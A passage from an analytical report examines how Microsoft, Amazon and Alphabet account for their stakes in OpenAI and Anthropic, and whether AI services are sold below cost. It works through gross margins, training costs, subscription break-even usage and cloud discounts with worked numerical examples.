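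Microsoft uses this method for OpenAI. Its investments in OpenAI reduced its pre-tax profit by $2.7 billion in the nine months to March 2025, then added $5.9 billion in the nine months to March 2026. Microsoft attributed the later gain mainly to a "dilution gain" from OpenAI's recapitalisation in October 2025, which reorganised OpenAI's ownership.

A dilution gain can occur when new investors pay a high price for shares. Suppose an investor owns half of a lab with net assets of $10 billion, so its stake is worth $5 billion in its accounts. New investors then pay the lab $30 billion for a 40% stake. The first investor now owns 30% of a lab with $40 billion of net assets, so its stake is worth $12 billion. It records a $7 billion gain without receiving any cash or selling any shares.

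These gains can also obscure the lab's losses. OpenAI had an operating loss of $9.3 billion between January and March 2026. A 27% share of that is about $2.5 billion, but Microsoft recorded a net loss of only $19 million from OpenAI for the quarter. Something must have offset most of Microsoft's share, perhaps another dilution gain, since OpenAI was raising money at the time.

Amazon and Alphabet account for Anthropic differently. US rules generally allow a company to keep shares that have no market price on its books at cost until a similar share changes hands at another price. The company then revalues its whole holding. According to the Amazon filing quoted in AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic preferred shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 because of the prices paid in Anthropic's funding rounds.

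The next table compares these gains with the profit of each company's cloud segment. Amazon's figures are gains it attributed entirely or mainly to Anthropic, while Alphabet's cover all its shareholdings.

| Company and quarter | Gain or loss on stakes, before tax ($ billions) | Net income ($ billions) | Cloud operating income ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, third quarter of 2025 | 9.5 | 21.2 | 11.4 |
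| Amazon, first quarter of 2026 | 16.8 | 30.3 | 14.2 |
| Amazon, second quarter of 2026 | 53.4 | 62.6 | 16.6 |
| Alphabet, third quarter of 2025 | 10.7 | 35.0 | 3.6 |
| Alphabet, third quarter of 2026 | −8.7 | 26.5 | 11.1 |

Amazon's gains in the first half of 2026 were $70.2 billion, more than twice AWS's operating income of $30.8 billion. About $12.3 billion of the first-quarter gain was an upward revaluation, which Fortune (2026) attributed to a funding round and the conversion of some of Amazon's notes into shares.

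Alphabet's largest gain was bigger still, at $99.03 billion for the second quarter of 2026 from stakes in companies including SpaceX and Anthropic, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). Alphabet's results do not show how much came from each. The loss in the following quarter reduced its net income by $6.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026).

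None of these gains and losses affects segment operating income. Google Cloud's profit tripled over a year in which Alphabet's net income fell by 24%. Amazon's net income also fell slightly in the third quarter of 2026, to $20.7 billion, because it had no investment gain to match the previous year's. S&P Global (2026) called operating income "a cleaner measure" of Amazon's second quarter because it excludes these gains and losses. Net income could make AI look either more or less profitable than it is.

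The two companies may now report larger swings in the value of their Anthropic shares. The shares have had a market price since November, so their owners will generally have to revalue them every quarter, even when Anthropic isn't raising money.

The gains do have economic value, because Amazon could sell some of its stake in Anthropic to pay for servers, though it would owe tax on the sale. Fortune cited estimates that the stake was worth $135 billion to $160 billion, based on Amazon owning a mid-to-high-teens percentage of Anthropic. But those estimates predate Anthropic's filing, and Rijo reports that one of the contracts caps Amazon's stake at 12%. If the cap covers all of Amazon's holdings in Anthropic, the stake was worth at most about $116 billion at Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion.

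### Subtracting the company's own money

Some of the money a cloud company invests in a lab may come back to it as revenue. In the simplest case, readers can exclude that money by subtracting the company's investment from what the lab paid it. The difference is the smallest amount of the lab's payments that could have come from other sources.

Suppose a lab takes in $10 billion from customers, $5 billion from a cloud company and $15 billion from other investors, and pays the cloud company $8 billion. At least $3 billion of that payment must come from customers or other investors. All $8 billion could come from them if the lab spends the cloud company's money on salaries. If the lab pays every bill from the same mix of money, one-sixth of the payment, or about $1.3 billion, is the cloud company's own investment coming back to it.

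OpenAI paid Microsoft $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026. Even if OpenAI had saved Microsoft's entire $13 billion investment and spent it on Microsoft's services that year, the remaining $11.1 billion would have come from other investors and customers. The true figure is probably much higher, because Microsoft made most of its investment in earlier years, when OpenAI was already spending heavily.

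Amazon does not publish how much Anthropic pays AWS, but we can calculate how much Amazon's investment could have raised AWS's revenue. According to Game Industry Library (2025), Amazon invested $1.3 billion in Anthropic's notes in the second quarter of 2025 and planned to invest $1.4 billion in the fourth. If Anthropic spent all $2.7 billion at AWS that year, that money made up 2% of AWS's revenue. Without it, AWS's growth would fall from about 20% to 17%.

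The same calculation would be misleading for 2026. Amazon invested $10 billion in Anthropic in the second quarter, when Anthropic's computing costs with all suppliers were about $5.6 billion. Anthropic's operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of the year, so it could have paid its bills without Amazon's investment. Most of the money must have gone into Anthropic's reserves and may pay for computing years later. Subtracting an investment in the quarter it was made can therefore remove revenue that the investment didn't fund.

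Subtracting a cloud company's own investment from its revenue also misses money that its customers received from other cloud companies. For example, Amazon's money may help OpenAI pay for Azure, and it would then appear as Microsoft's revenue. No public account records which investor's money paid which supplier. Credits are easier to trace because the lab can spend them only with the company that issued them, but Microsoft hasn't published when OpenAI used its credits.

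### Whether the investments inflate demand

Zitron argues that a good part of the money the labs spend with hyperscalers originally came from the hyperscalers. The best evidence for this is OpenAI's latest funding round, announced in February 2026. Amazon was to provide up to $50 billion of the $110 billion and Nvidia $30 billion. Amazon's first $15 billion and Nvidia's $30 billion add up to $45 billion, the same amount of cash OpenAI expected to burn in 2026. Without this money from its suppliers, OpenAI would have had to find other investors, spend its reserves faster or buy less computing.

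Anthropic also relied heavily on its suppliers for funding at first. Amazon's $8 billion and Google's $3 billion made up at least 36% of the roughly $30.3 billion that Anthropic had raised by the end of 2025. But Anthropic had used only about $10 billion of that by then. If it drew on all its investors' money in proportion, about $2.6 billion of what it used came from Amazon, compared with AWS's total revenue of $236.3 billion in 2024 and 2025.

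The labs also have other investors and many paying customers. By June 2026, Amazon had provided only 13% of the money Anthropic had raised. PitchBook counted more than 1,000 Anthropic customers with contracts worth over $1 million a year. OpenAI's customers are expected to pay it about $35 billion in 2026.

Some of those customers are also investors. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Microsoft and SoftBank, a Japanese company that owns part of OpenAI, together supplied about 9% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025. PitchBook warned that it would substantially lower its rating of Anthropic's revenue if growth in spending by existing customers proved much weaker without Google and Amazon. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but the buyers there are mostly other businesses.

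The effect on demand also depends on whether the hyperscalers have spare capacity. If the company in the worked example could have rented the same servers to another customer for $5 billion, its investment changed who used them but not how much revenue it earned. It would also have had $5 billion more in cash without the deal. If the servers would otherwise have stood idle, the investment created the sale. Computing capacity is in short supply, so the first case is probably closer to current conditions.

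But a shortage today doesn't rule out circular financing of future data centres. OpenAI's promise to buy $138 billion of services from AWS gives Amazon a reason to build, and OpenAI might have promised less without Amazon's $50 billion investment. If OpenAI's revenue falls short, Amazon could end up with both too many servers and a stake that has lost value. Circular financing is therefore a more serious concern for OpenAI's commitments than for the revenue cloud companies have already reported.

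### Why this money is not venture capital in the usual sense

Venture funds invest money raised from pension funds, universities and others, and make a return when they sell their shares. The hyperscalers invest their own cash. They also gain when the labs buy their cloud services, so they may accept a lower return on the shares than a venture fund would.

They usually get less control as well. Amazon's preferred shares carry no votes. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* describes non-voting stock as the established form for such deals because it gives the investor a financial interest without control and has historically avoided formal merger reviews. Anthropic has a separate class of non-voting shares, and its S-1 describes the holders as primarily "strategic business partners".

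For the subsidy claim, the main difference between a cloud company's investment and venture capital is who loses money if the lab fails. When Amazon invests in Anthropic and Anthropic spends the money at AWS, Amazon's shareholders have paid for the computing. This is closer to a cross-subsidy, or to a manufacturer lending customers the money to buy its products, than to venture investors covering Amazon's costs. Counting the investment as venture capital would treat Amazon's own cash as an outside subsidy.

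The first $110 billion of OpenAI's 2026 funding round came entirely from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, all listed companies. The previous section estimated that OpenAI's investors as a whole supplied 13% to 17% of Azure's revenue in the third quarter. Venture funds, which invested in OpenAI in other rounds, must have supplied less than that, and possibly much less.

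## Whether AI services are sold below cost

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid almost seven times the direct cost of serving them, yet the company made a small operating loss. Depending on which costs we count, Anthropic sold its services either at a large profit or slightly below cost.

### Four meanings of "below cost"

Suppose a lab charges $1.00 for a programming task its model completes. The table adds the lab's costs one at a time, averaged over all the tasks it sells.

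| Costs counted | Added cost ($) | Total cost ($) | Left from $1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost: the computing that one more task uses | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Serving cost: also idle servers and customer support | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Cost with training: also building the model | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Full cost: also a return on investors' capital | 0.15 | 1.10 | −0.10 |

Idle servers are a cost because a lab pays around the clock for the capacity it needs in its busiest hour. Training costs include researchers' pay and failed experiments. The return on capital is what investors could have earned elsewhere. The price of $1.00 is more than three times the extra cost but still ten cents below the full cost.

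Whether new customers increase or reduce the loss depends on which of these costs the price fails to cover. If the price is below the extra cost, every new customer makes the loss larger. If the price covers the serving cost but not training, new customers make the loss smaller, because training a model costs the same however many people use it. If the invented lab sold twice as many tasks, training would cost 20 cents per task instead of 40, and the full cost would fall to 90 cents or less. The lab would then make an adequate profit without raising its price.

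### What it costs the labs to serve customers

Kahn reports that Anthropic's cost of revenue, the direct cost of what it sells, was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Its revenue was $16.3 billion, so its gross margin was about 85%. Palazzolo gives the same margin in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The cost of revenue had risen 135% in a year, so it was about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue in that period was only $1.2 billion, so the gross margin was roughly 12%.

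Outsiders had expected a much lower margin. Before the filing, PitchBook estimated about 44% for the second quarter, and Newton's range for the two labs was 33% to 44%. The gap may come from different decisions about which computing counts as serving customers. Subtracting all of Anthropic's computing costs, including training, from its revenue leaves 45% of revenue for the first half and 52% for the second quarter.

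Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the half-year, according to EconoTimes. If its cost of revenue was all computing, serving customers took 27% of that total. The other 73%, or $6.5 billion, went mostly on training and research, though it could also include computing for free users. Labs have some choice about where they record free use, and recording it as research or marketing raises their reported gross margin. Total computing costs include free use wherever the lab records it.

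The best figures for OpenAI are its 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Cape Fear Advisors traces both to audited accounts that Zitron made public. The next table shows each lab's costs divided by its revenue. OpenAI's direct cost is based on Newton's range of gross margins. Its computing cost is based on Zitron's figure for Azure alone, so the true computing cost may be higher.

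| Cost per dollar of revenue | Anthropic, first half of 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cost of serving customers | $0.88 | $0.15 | $0.56 to $0.67 |
| All computing, including training | $2.01 | $0.55 | At least $1.32 |
| All operating costs | $2.80 | $1.04 | $2.60 |

In every period, OpenAI and Anthropic both charged customers more than the direct cost of serving them. With training included, OpenAI's 2025 revenue did not cover its computing costs, and Anthropic's revenue covered its own computing costs only from 2026.

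Operating costs also include marketing and administration, so covering them is a stricter test than covering only the costs of serving customers and training models. If Kahn's $9.7 billion for research is the whole research budget, including salaries, then serving customers and developing models together cost Anthropic 74 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. Its prices would then have covered both, and the operating loss would have come from sales, administration and other costs.

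The fees that cloud companies keep for reselling Anthropic's models should arguably count as a direct cost. Before the filing, Futurum Group wrote that Anthropic records these fees as sales and marketing. The cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 48% of revenue. If the companies kept 20% of that, their fees were about $1.6 billion, and counting them as a direct cost lowers the margin from 85% to 76%.

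### The third quarter and the price of scarce capacity

Computing and infrastructure took up a larger share of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research profile of the company, reports that they cost $9.9 billion, or 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. The profile notes that this ratio is not a gross margin because it includes much more than the cost of answering customers.

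About half of that bill was the $5.0 billion of capacity that Anthropic rented at short notice. The passage Rijo quotes from the prospectus does not include the premium over long contracts. A premium of only 13% would explain the quarter's operating loss of $567 million, because Anthropic would then have broken even by renting the same capacity on long contracts.

The cost of answering one more question depends on whether a lab has spare capacity. A lab with idle servers pays little more than the price of the electricity. A lab that has run out of capacity has to rent more at the short-term price, so an additional customer can cost more to serve than the average one. During a shortage, growth can therefore be unprofitable even if average costs are low.

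Whether Anthropic has ever covered its full cost, including a return to investors, depends on how much of its capital we count. It made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. At a required return of 10% a year, that was enough to cover the $250 million or so a quarter due on the roughly $10 billion Anthropic had used by the end of 2025, but not the $3.5 billion a quarter due on all $141.1 billion it had raised. The $10 billion is a fairer basis for judging prices, because most of the money raised was in reserves earning interest. But over the first nine months of 2026 Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.3 billion, so it did not cover its full cost for that period on either measure.

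### Whether training is a one-off cost

A lab could argue that training is an investment, like building a factory, and that customers needn't pay for it in the year it happens. This argument is stronger the longer a model earns money. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) found that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old. A lab in that position has to keep training new models to keep its customers, so training is closer to a running cost than to a factory that lasts for decades.

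Subtracting this year's training costs from this year's revenue can understate how profitable a growing lab's models are. Suppose a lab spends $2 billion training a model. Over the next six months, the model brings in $6 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, while the lab spends $4 billion training a larger successor. The first model has made $3 billion in profit over its life, but the lab's accounts for those six months show a profit of only $1 billion because they include the successor's training cost instead of the first model's.

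We can also match Anthropic's models with their own training costs. Anthropic spent about $5.0 billion on computing in the second half of 2025. Suppose all of that went on training the models it sold in the first half of 2026, and we charge it to that half-year in place of the $6.5 billion Anthropic spent on computing for purposes other than serving customers. The operating loss of $0.7 billion then becomes a profit of about $0.9 billion, so Anthropic is close to breaking even either way.

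OpenAI would still have made a loss in 2025 after the same adjustment. Its operating costs exceeded its revenue by $20.9 billion, which is more than the total it paid Microsoft that year, including the cost of training models and serving customers on Azure.

### Pay-per-use access

Businesses and programmers mostly pay labs for each token a model reads or writes. According to Sacra, Anthropic earned $26.3 billion, or 79% of its revenue, from such usage-based charges in the first nine months of 2026. The prices below are in dollars per million tokens.

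| Anthropic model | Text the model reads | Text the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 4 | 20 |
| Fable 5.1 | 10 | 50 |

Usage-based charges, which supply most of Anthropic's revenue, came to $13.1 billion in the first half of the year, more than five times the company's entire cost of revenue. Overall, therefore, these charges could not have been below the direct cost of serving customers. Customers pay less for text the model has recently processed and for work that can wait. A particular model or a heavily discounted contract could still lose money.

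### Flat subscriptions and heavy users

A subscriber pays the same fee whether they ask one question a week or have the model write software all day. Anthropic charges individuals $20 a month for its Pro plan and $100 or $200 for Max plans with higher limits.

Pay-per-use prices include the lab's profit, so they overstate what usage costs the lab. People who argue that subscriptions are subsidised often compare the fee with these prices. If a programmer on the $200 plan has Opus 5.5 read 100 million tokens and write 5 million in a month, the usage would come to $500 at pay-per-use prices. At Anthropic's average direct cost of 15 cents per dollar of revenue, it would cost the lab about $75, so the lab would make money on the programmer.

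The next table shows how much a subscriber could use, measured at list prices, before costing the lab more than the fee.

| Monthly fee | Break-even usage if serving costs 15 cents per dollar of list price | Break-even usage if it costs 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $133 | $40 |
| $100 | $667 | $200 |
| $200 | $1,333 | $400 |

The 15 cents is an average over all of Anthropic's sales, so it is only a rough guide to any one plan. But subscribers as a group paid more than they cost to serve in the first half of 2026, provided Anthropic records all the computing they use as cost of revenue. Its revenue was $16.3 billion, of which $13.1 billion was usage-based, leaving about $3.2 billion from subscriptions. Its total cost of revenue was $2.4 billion, so subscription fees would have covered it even if all of it had been spent on serving subscribers.

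Some subscribers almost certainly cost more to serve than they pay. Suppose a lab has 100 subscribers at $20 a month. Ninety of them cost $4 each to serve and ten cost $80 each. The lab takes in $2,000 and spends $1,160, so it makes a profit even though it loses $60 on each heavy user. The light users' fees cover that loss, without any investor's money.

If 30 of the 100 subscribers became heavy users, the lab would spend $2,680 and lose money. Agents that work for hours without supervision make heavy use more likely, because a person no longer has to type each request. Labs can respond by limiting usage or charging for it. Anthropic's self-service plan for large organisations charges from $20 a month per person, plus pay-per-use prices for all usage, so the customer pays for heavy use.

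### Free use

A free service is priced below cost by any definition. The lab may offer it as marketing, hoping that some users will later subscribe, or it may sell advertising. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, and OpenAI has tested advertisements in the free version and in Go, a subscription plan. Anthropic has promised to keep advertisements out of Claude.

Free use can be expensive in total even when each answer costs little. If serving a free user costs 50 cents a month, serving a billion of them costs $6 billion a year, about a sixth of OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026. Of the services that labs offer, free use is the clearest case of investors' money paying for something users get, though revenue from paying customers may cover some of it too.

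A lab's gross margin can be high even when its service as a whole barely breaks even, if paying customers cover their own costs and the lab records the cost of free use elsewhere. This was not the case at Anthropic in the first half of 2026, at least for computing, because its total computing bill was 55 cents per dollar of revenue. It cannot be ruled out for OpenAI, whose payments for Azure alone exceeded its revenue in 2025.

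### Firms that host other companies' models

The labs' prices can also be checked without their accounts, by comparing them with the prices of hosted open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A firm that hosts such a model pays for servers, electricity and support but not for training. If many firms compete to host the same model, the price should settle near the cost of serving it plus a modest return.

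Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released in July 2026, is useful for this comparison because it is very large, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). American hosts such as Fireworks offer it. Sacra describes Chinese open-weight models as lower-cost alternatives to Anthropic's and says they put pressure on its pay-per-use business. We should expect this if Anthropic's prices are well above its serving costs. If it were selling far below the cost of computing, an unsubsidised host would struggle to undercut it with a model of similar size.

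Anthropic's accounts suggest a cost of 15 cents per dollar charged. At that rate, Opus 5.5's output, which sells for $20 per million tokens, would cost roughly $3 to produce. If a host charged close to $3 for a model of similar size, that would support the accounts. If every host had to charge nearly $20, the accounts would probably be leaving out a large part of the cost.

This comparison has two weaknesses. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, so we can't be sure that the models being compared need similar amounts of computing. The host may also be selling below cost. Fireworks, for example, has raised venture capital, so its investors could be subsidising a low price. Prices from several hosts are better evidence than a price from one, especially if some make a profit or have no venture funding.

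### Why falling prices do not show a subsidy

AI prices have fallen quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster than that average. For example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall.

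A price cut can come from lower costs, a smaller profit margin or a subsidy. Suppose a service sells for $10 and costs $8 to provide. A year later it sells for $2 and costs 60 cents. The price has fallen by 80%, but the margin has risen from 20% to 70%. Better chips, smaller models and more efficient software can all lower the cost of an answer.

A subsidy alone could not explain price falls this large for long. If a lab started by charging what its service cost, and that cost stayed the same, a 13-fold fall each year would bring the price to 8% of cost after one year and 0.6% after two. Anthropic would then have lost heavily on every sale. Instead, its direct cost per dollar of revenue fell from 88 cents in the first half of 2025 to 15 cents in the first half of 2026.

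Epoch AI's estimate follows a fixed level of ability, but most customers switch to better models as they come out. A lab can therefore maintain its revenue even as its old capabilities become very cheap. Anthropic estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is 3% to 4% of the revenue it would otherwise have had, and revenue still grew 47%.

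### AI inside Google Search, Copilot and Muse

It is harder to tell whether the hyperscalers' own AI products cover their costs, because many of them have no separate price. Google does not charge for the AI-written answers in Search. Their running costs fall under the Google Services segment, along with those of ordinary search results, YouTube and Android, and most of that segment's revenue comes from advertisers.

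The segment's margin shows only that the AI answers have not severely damaged its profits. Google Services had operating income of about 41% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, almost exactly the same as in 2025. If the AI answers had cost $2 billion to run in that quarter and earned nothing, they would have lowered the margin by only two percentage points, which more profitable advertisements could easily have offset. The segment's costs also exclude most of the cost of training the AI models.

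Microsoft charges for many versions of Copilot, but it reports the revenue and computing costs in its Agents and Infra segment, together with Azure and the rest of Microsoft 365. With a flat monthly fee per person, Microsoft runs the same risk from heavy users as the labs do.

Microsoft has been moving Copilot towards usage-based billing. This may mean that some users cost more to serve than they paid, but Microsoft would also have reason to charge heavy users more if they were all already profitable. The change therefore doesn't show whether Microsoft lost money on any users in the past, though it makes future losses less likely.

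Meta has come closest to admitting that it sells an AI service below cost. It is counting on a more than tenfold gain in efficiency to make its Muse agent profitable. At Epoch AI's average rate of decline, costs would take about 11 months to fall tenfold. Muse would take longer to become profitable if Meta used part of the gain to make it more capable, as its competitors are likely to do with their agents.

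Even Meta's accounts do not show the size of the loss. Meta's revenue from everything except advertising was about $1.5 billion in the third quarter, so Muse could not have earned more than that from fees. Muse's costs are much harder to identify because Meta also uses AI computing to choose which posts and advertisements to show.

### Whether the labs get cheap computing

All the figures for the labs' costs rest on the assumption that the labs pay a realistic price for computing. If a cloud company sells computing to a lab for less than it costs to provide, the lab's margin looks better than it should, and the cloud company bears the loss.

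A discount from the list price does not by itself show that a cloud company is selling below cost. Suppose an hour on a server costs the company $2.00 to provide and has a list price of $4.00. An AI lab that pays $2.50 gets a discount of almost 40%, but the cloud company still makes a profit. If the lab pays $1.50, the cloud company loses 50 cents an hour, and the lab's accounts understate the cost of providing its computing by a quarter.

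Long contracts are also cheaper because a lab that commits to several years relieves the cloud company of the risk that the server will stand idle. A server that costs $1.90 an hour to own has to earn $2.00 per rented hour to break even if customers rent it 95% of the time, but $3.17 if they rent it 60% of the time. A shortage also raises short-term prices. The difference that Anthropic reported between short-term and multi-year prices is therefore weak evidence that its long contracts are below cost.

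Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 would have covered the full cost of its computing unless its suppliers charged, on average, at least 45% less than their own costs. For revenue to fall short of cost of revenue alone, the discount would have to be about 85%. But even a small discount would matter to Anthropic's operating result, which was close to zero. If suppliers had charged 10% below cost, paying the full cost would have added about $1.0 billion to its operating loss.

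OpenAI's margin depends heavily on Microsoft, which received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If OpenAI's gross margin was 33%, the bottom of Newton's range, its sales would have lost money at the true cost of computing only if Microsoft had charged it at least about 38% below cost. The discount would have to be larger if some of the payments were Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, which is not a charge for computing.

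Smaller losses might not be visible in the cloud companies' accounts. If Anthropic's suppliers had charged it 30% below cost, they would have lost about $3.8 billion in the first half of 2026. AWS alone had operating income of $30.8 billion in that period, so a loss of this size, divided among several suppliers, could go unnoticed. The shortage of computing makes selling below cost less likely, because a cloud company with other customers waiting has little reason to do so. A cloud company that owns shares in a lab has more reason, since a cheaper contract can raise the value of its stake. The cloud company's shareholders would then bear any loss, and venture investors would be among those who gained.
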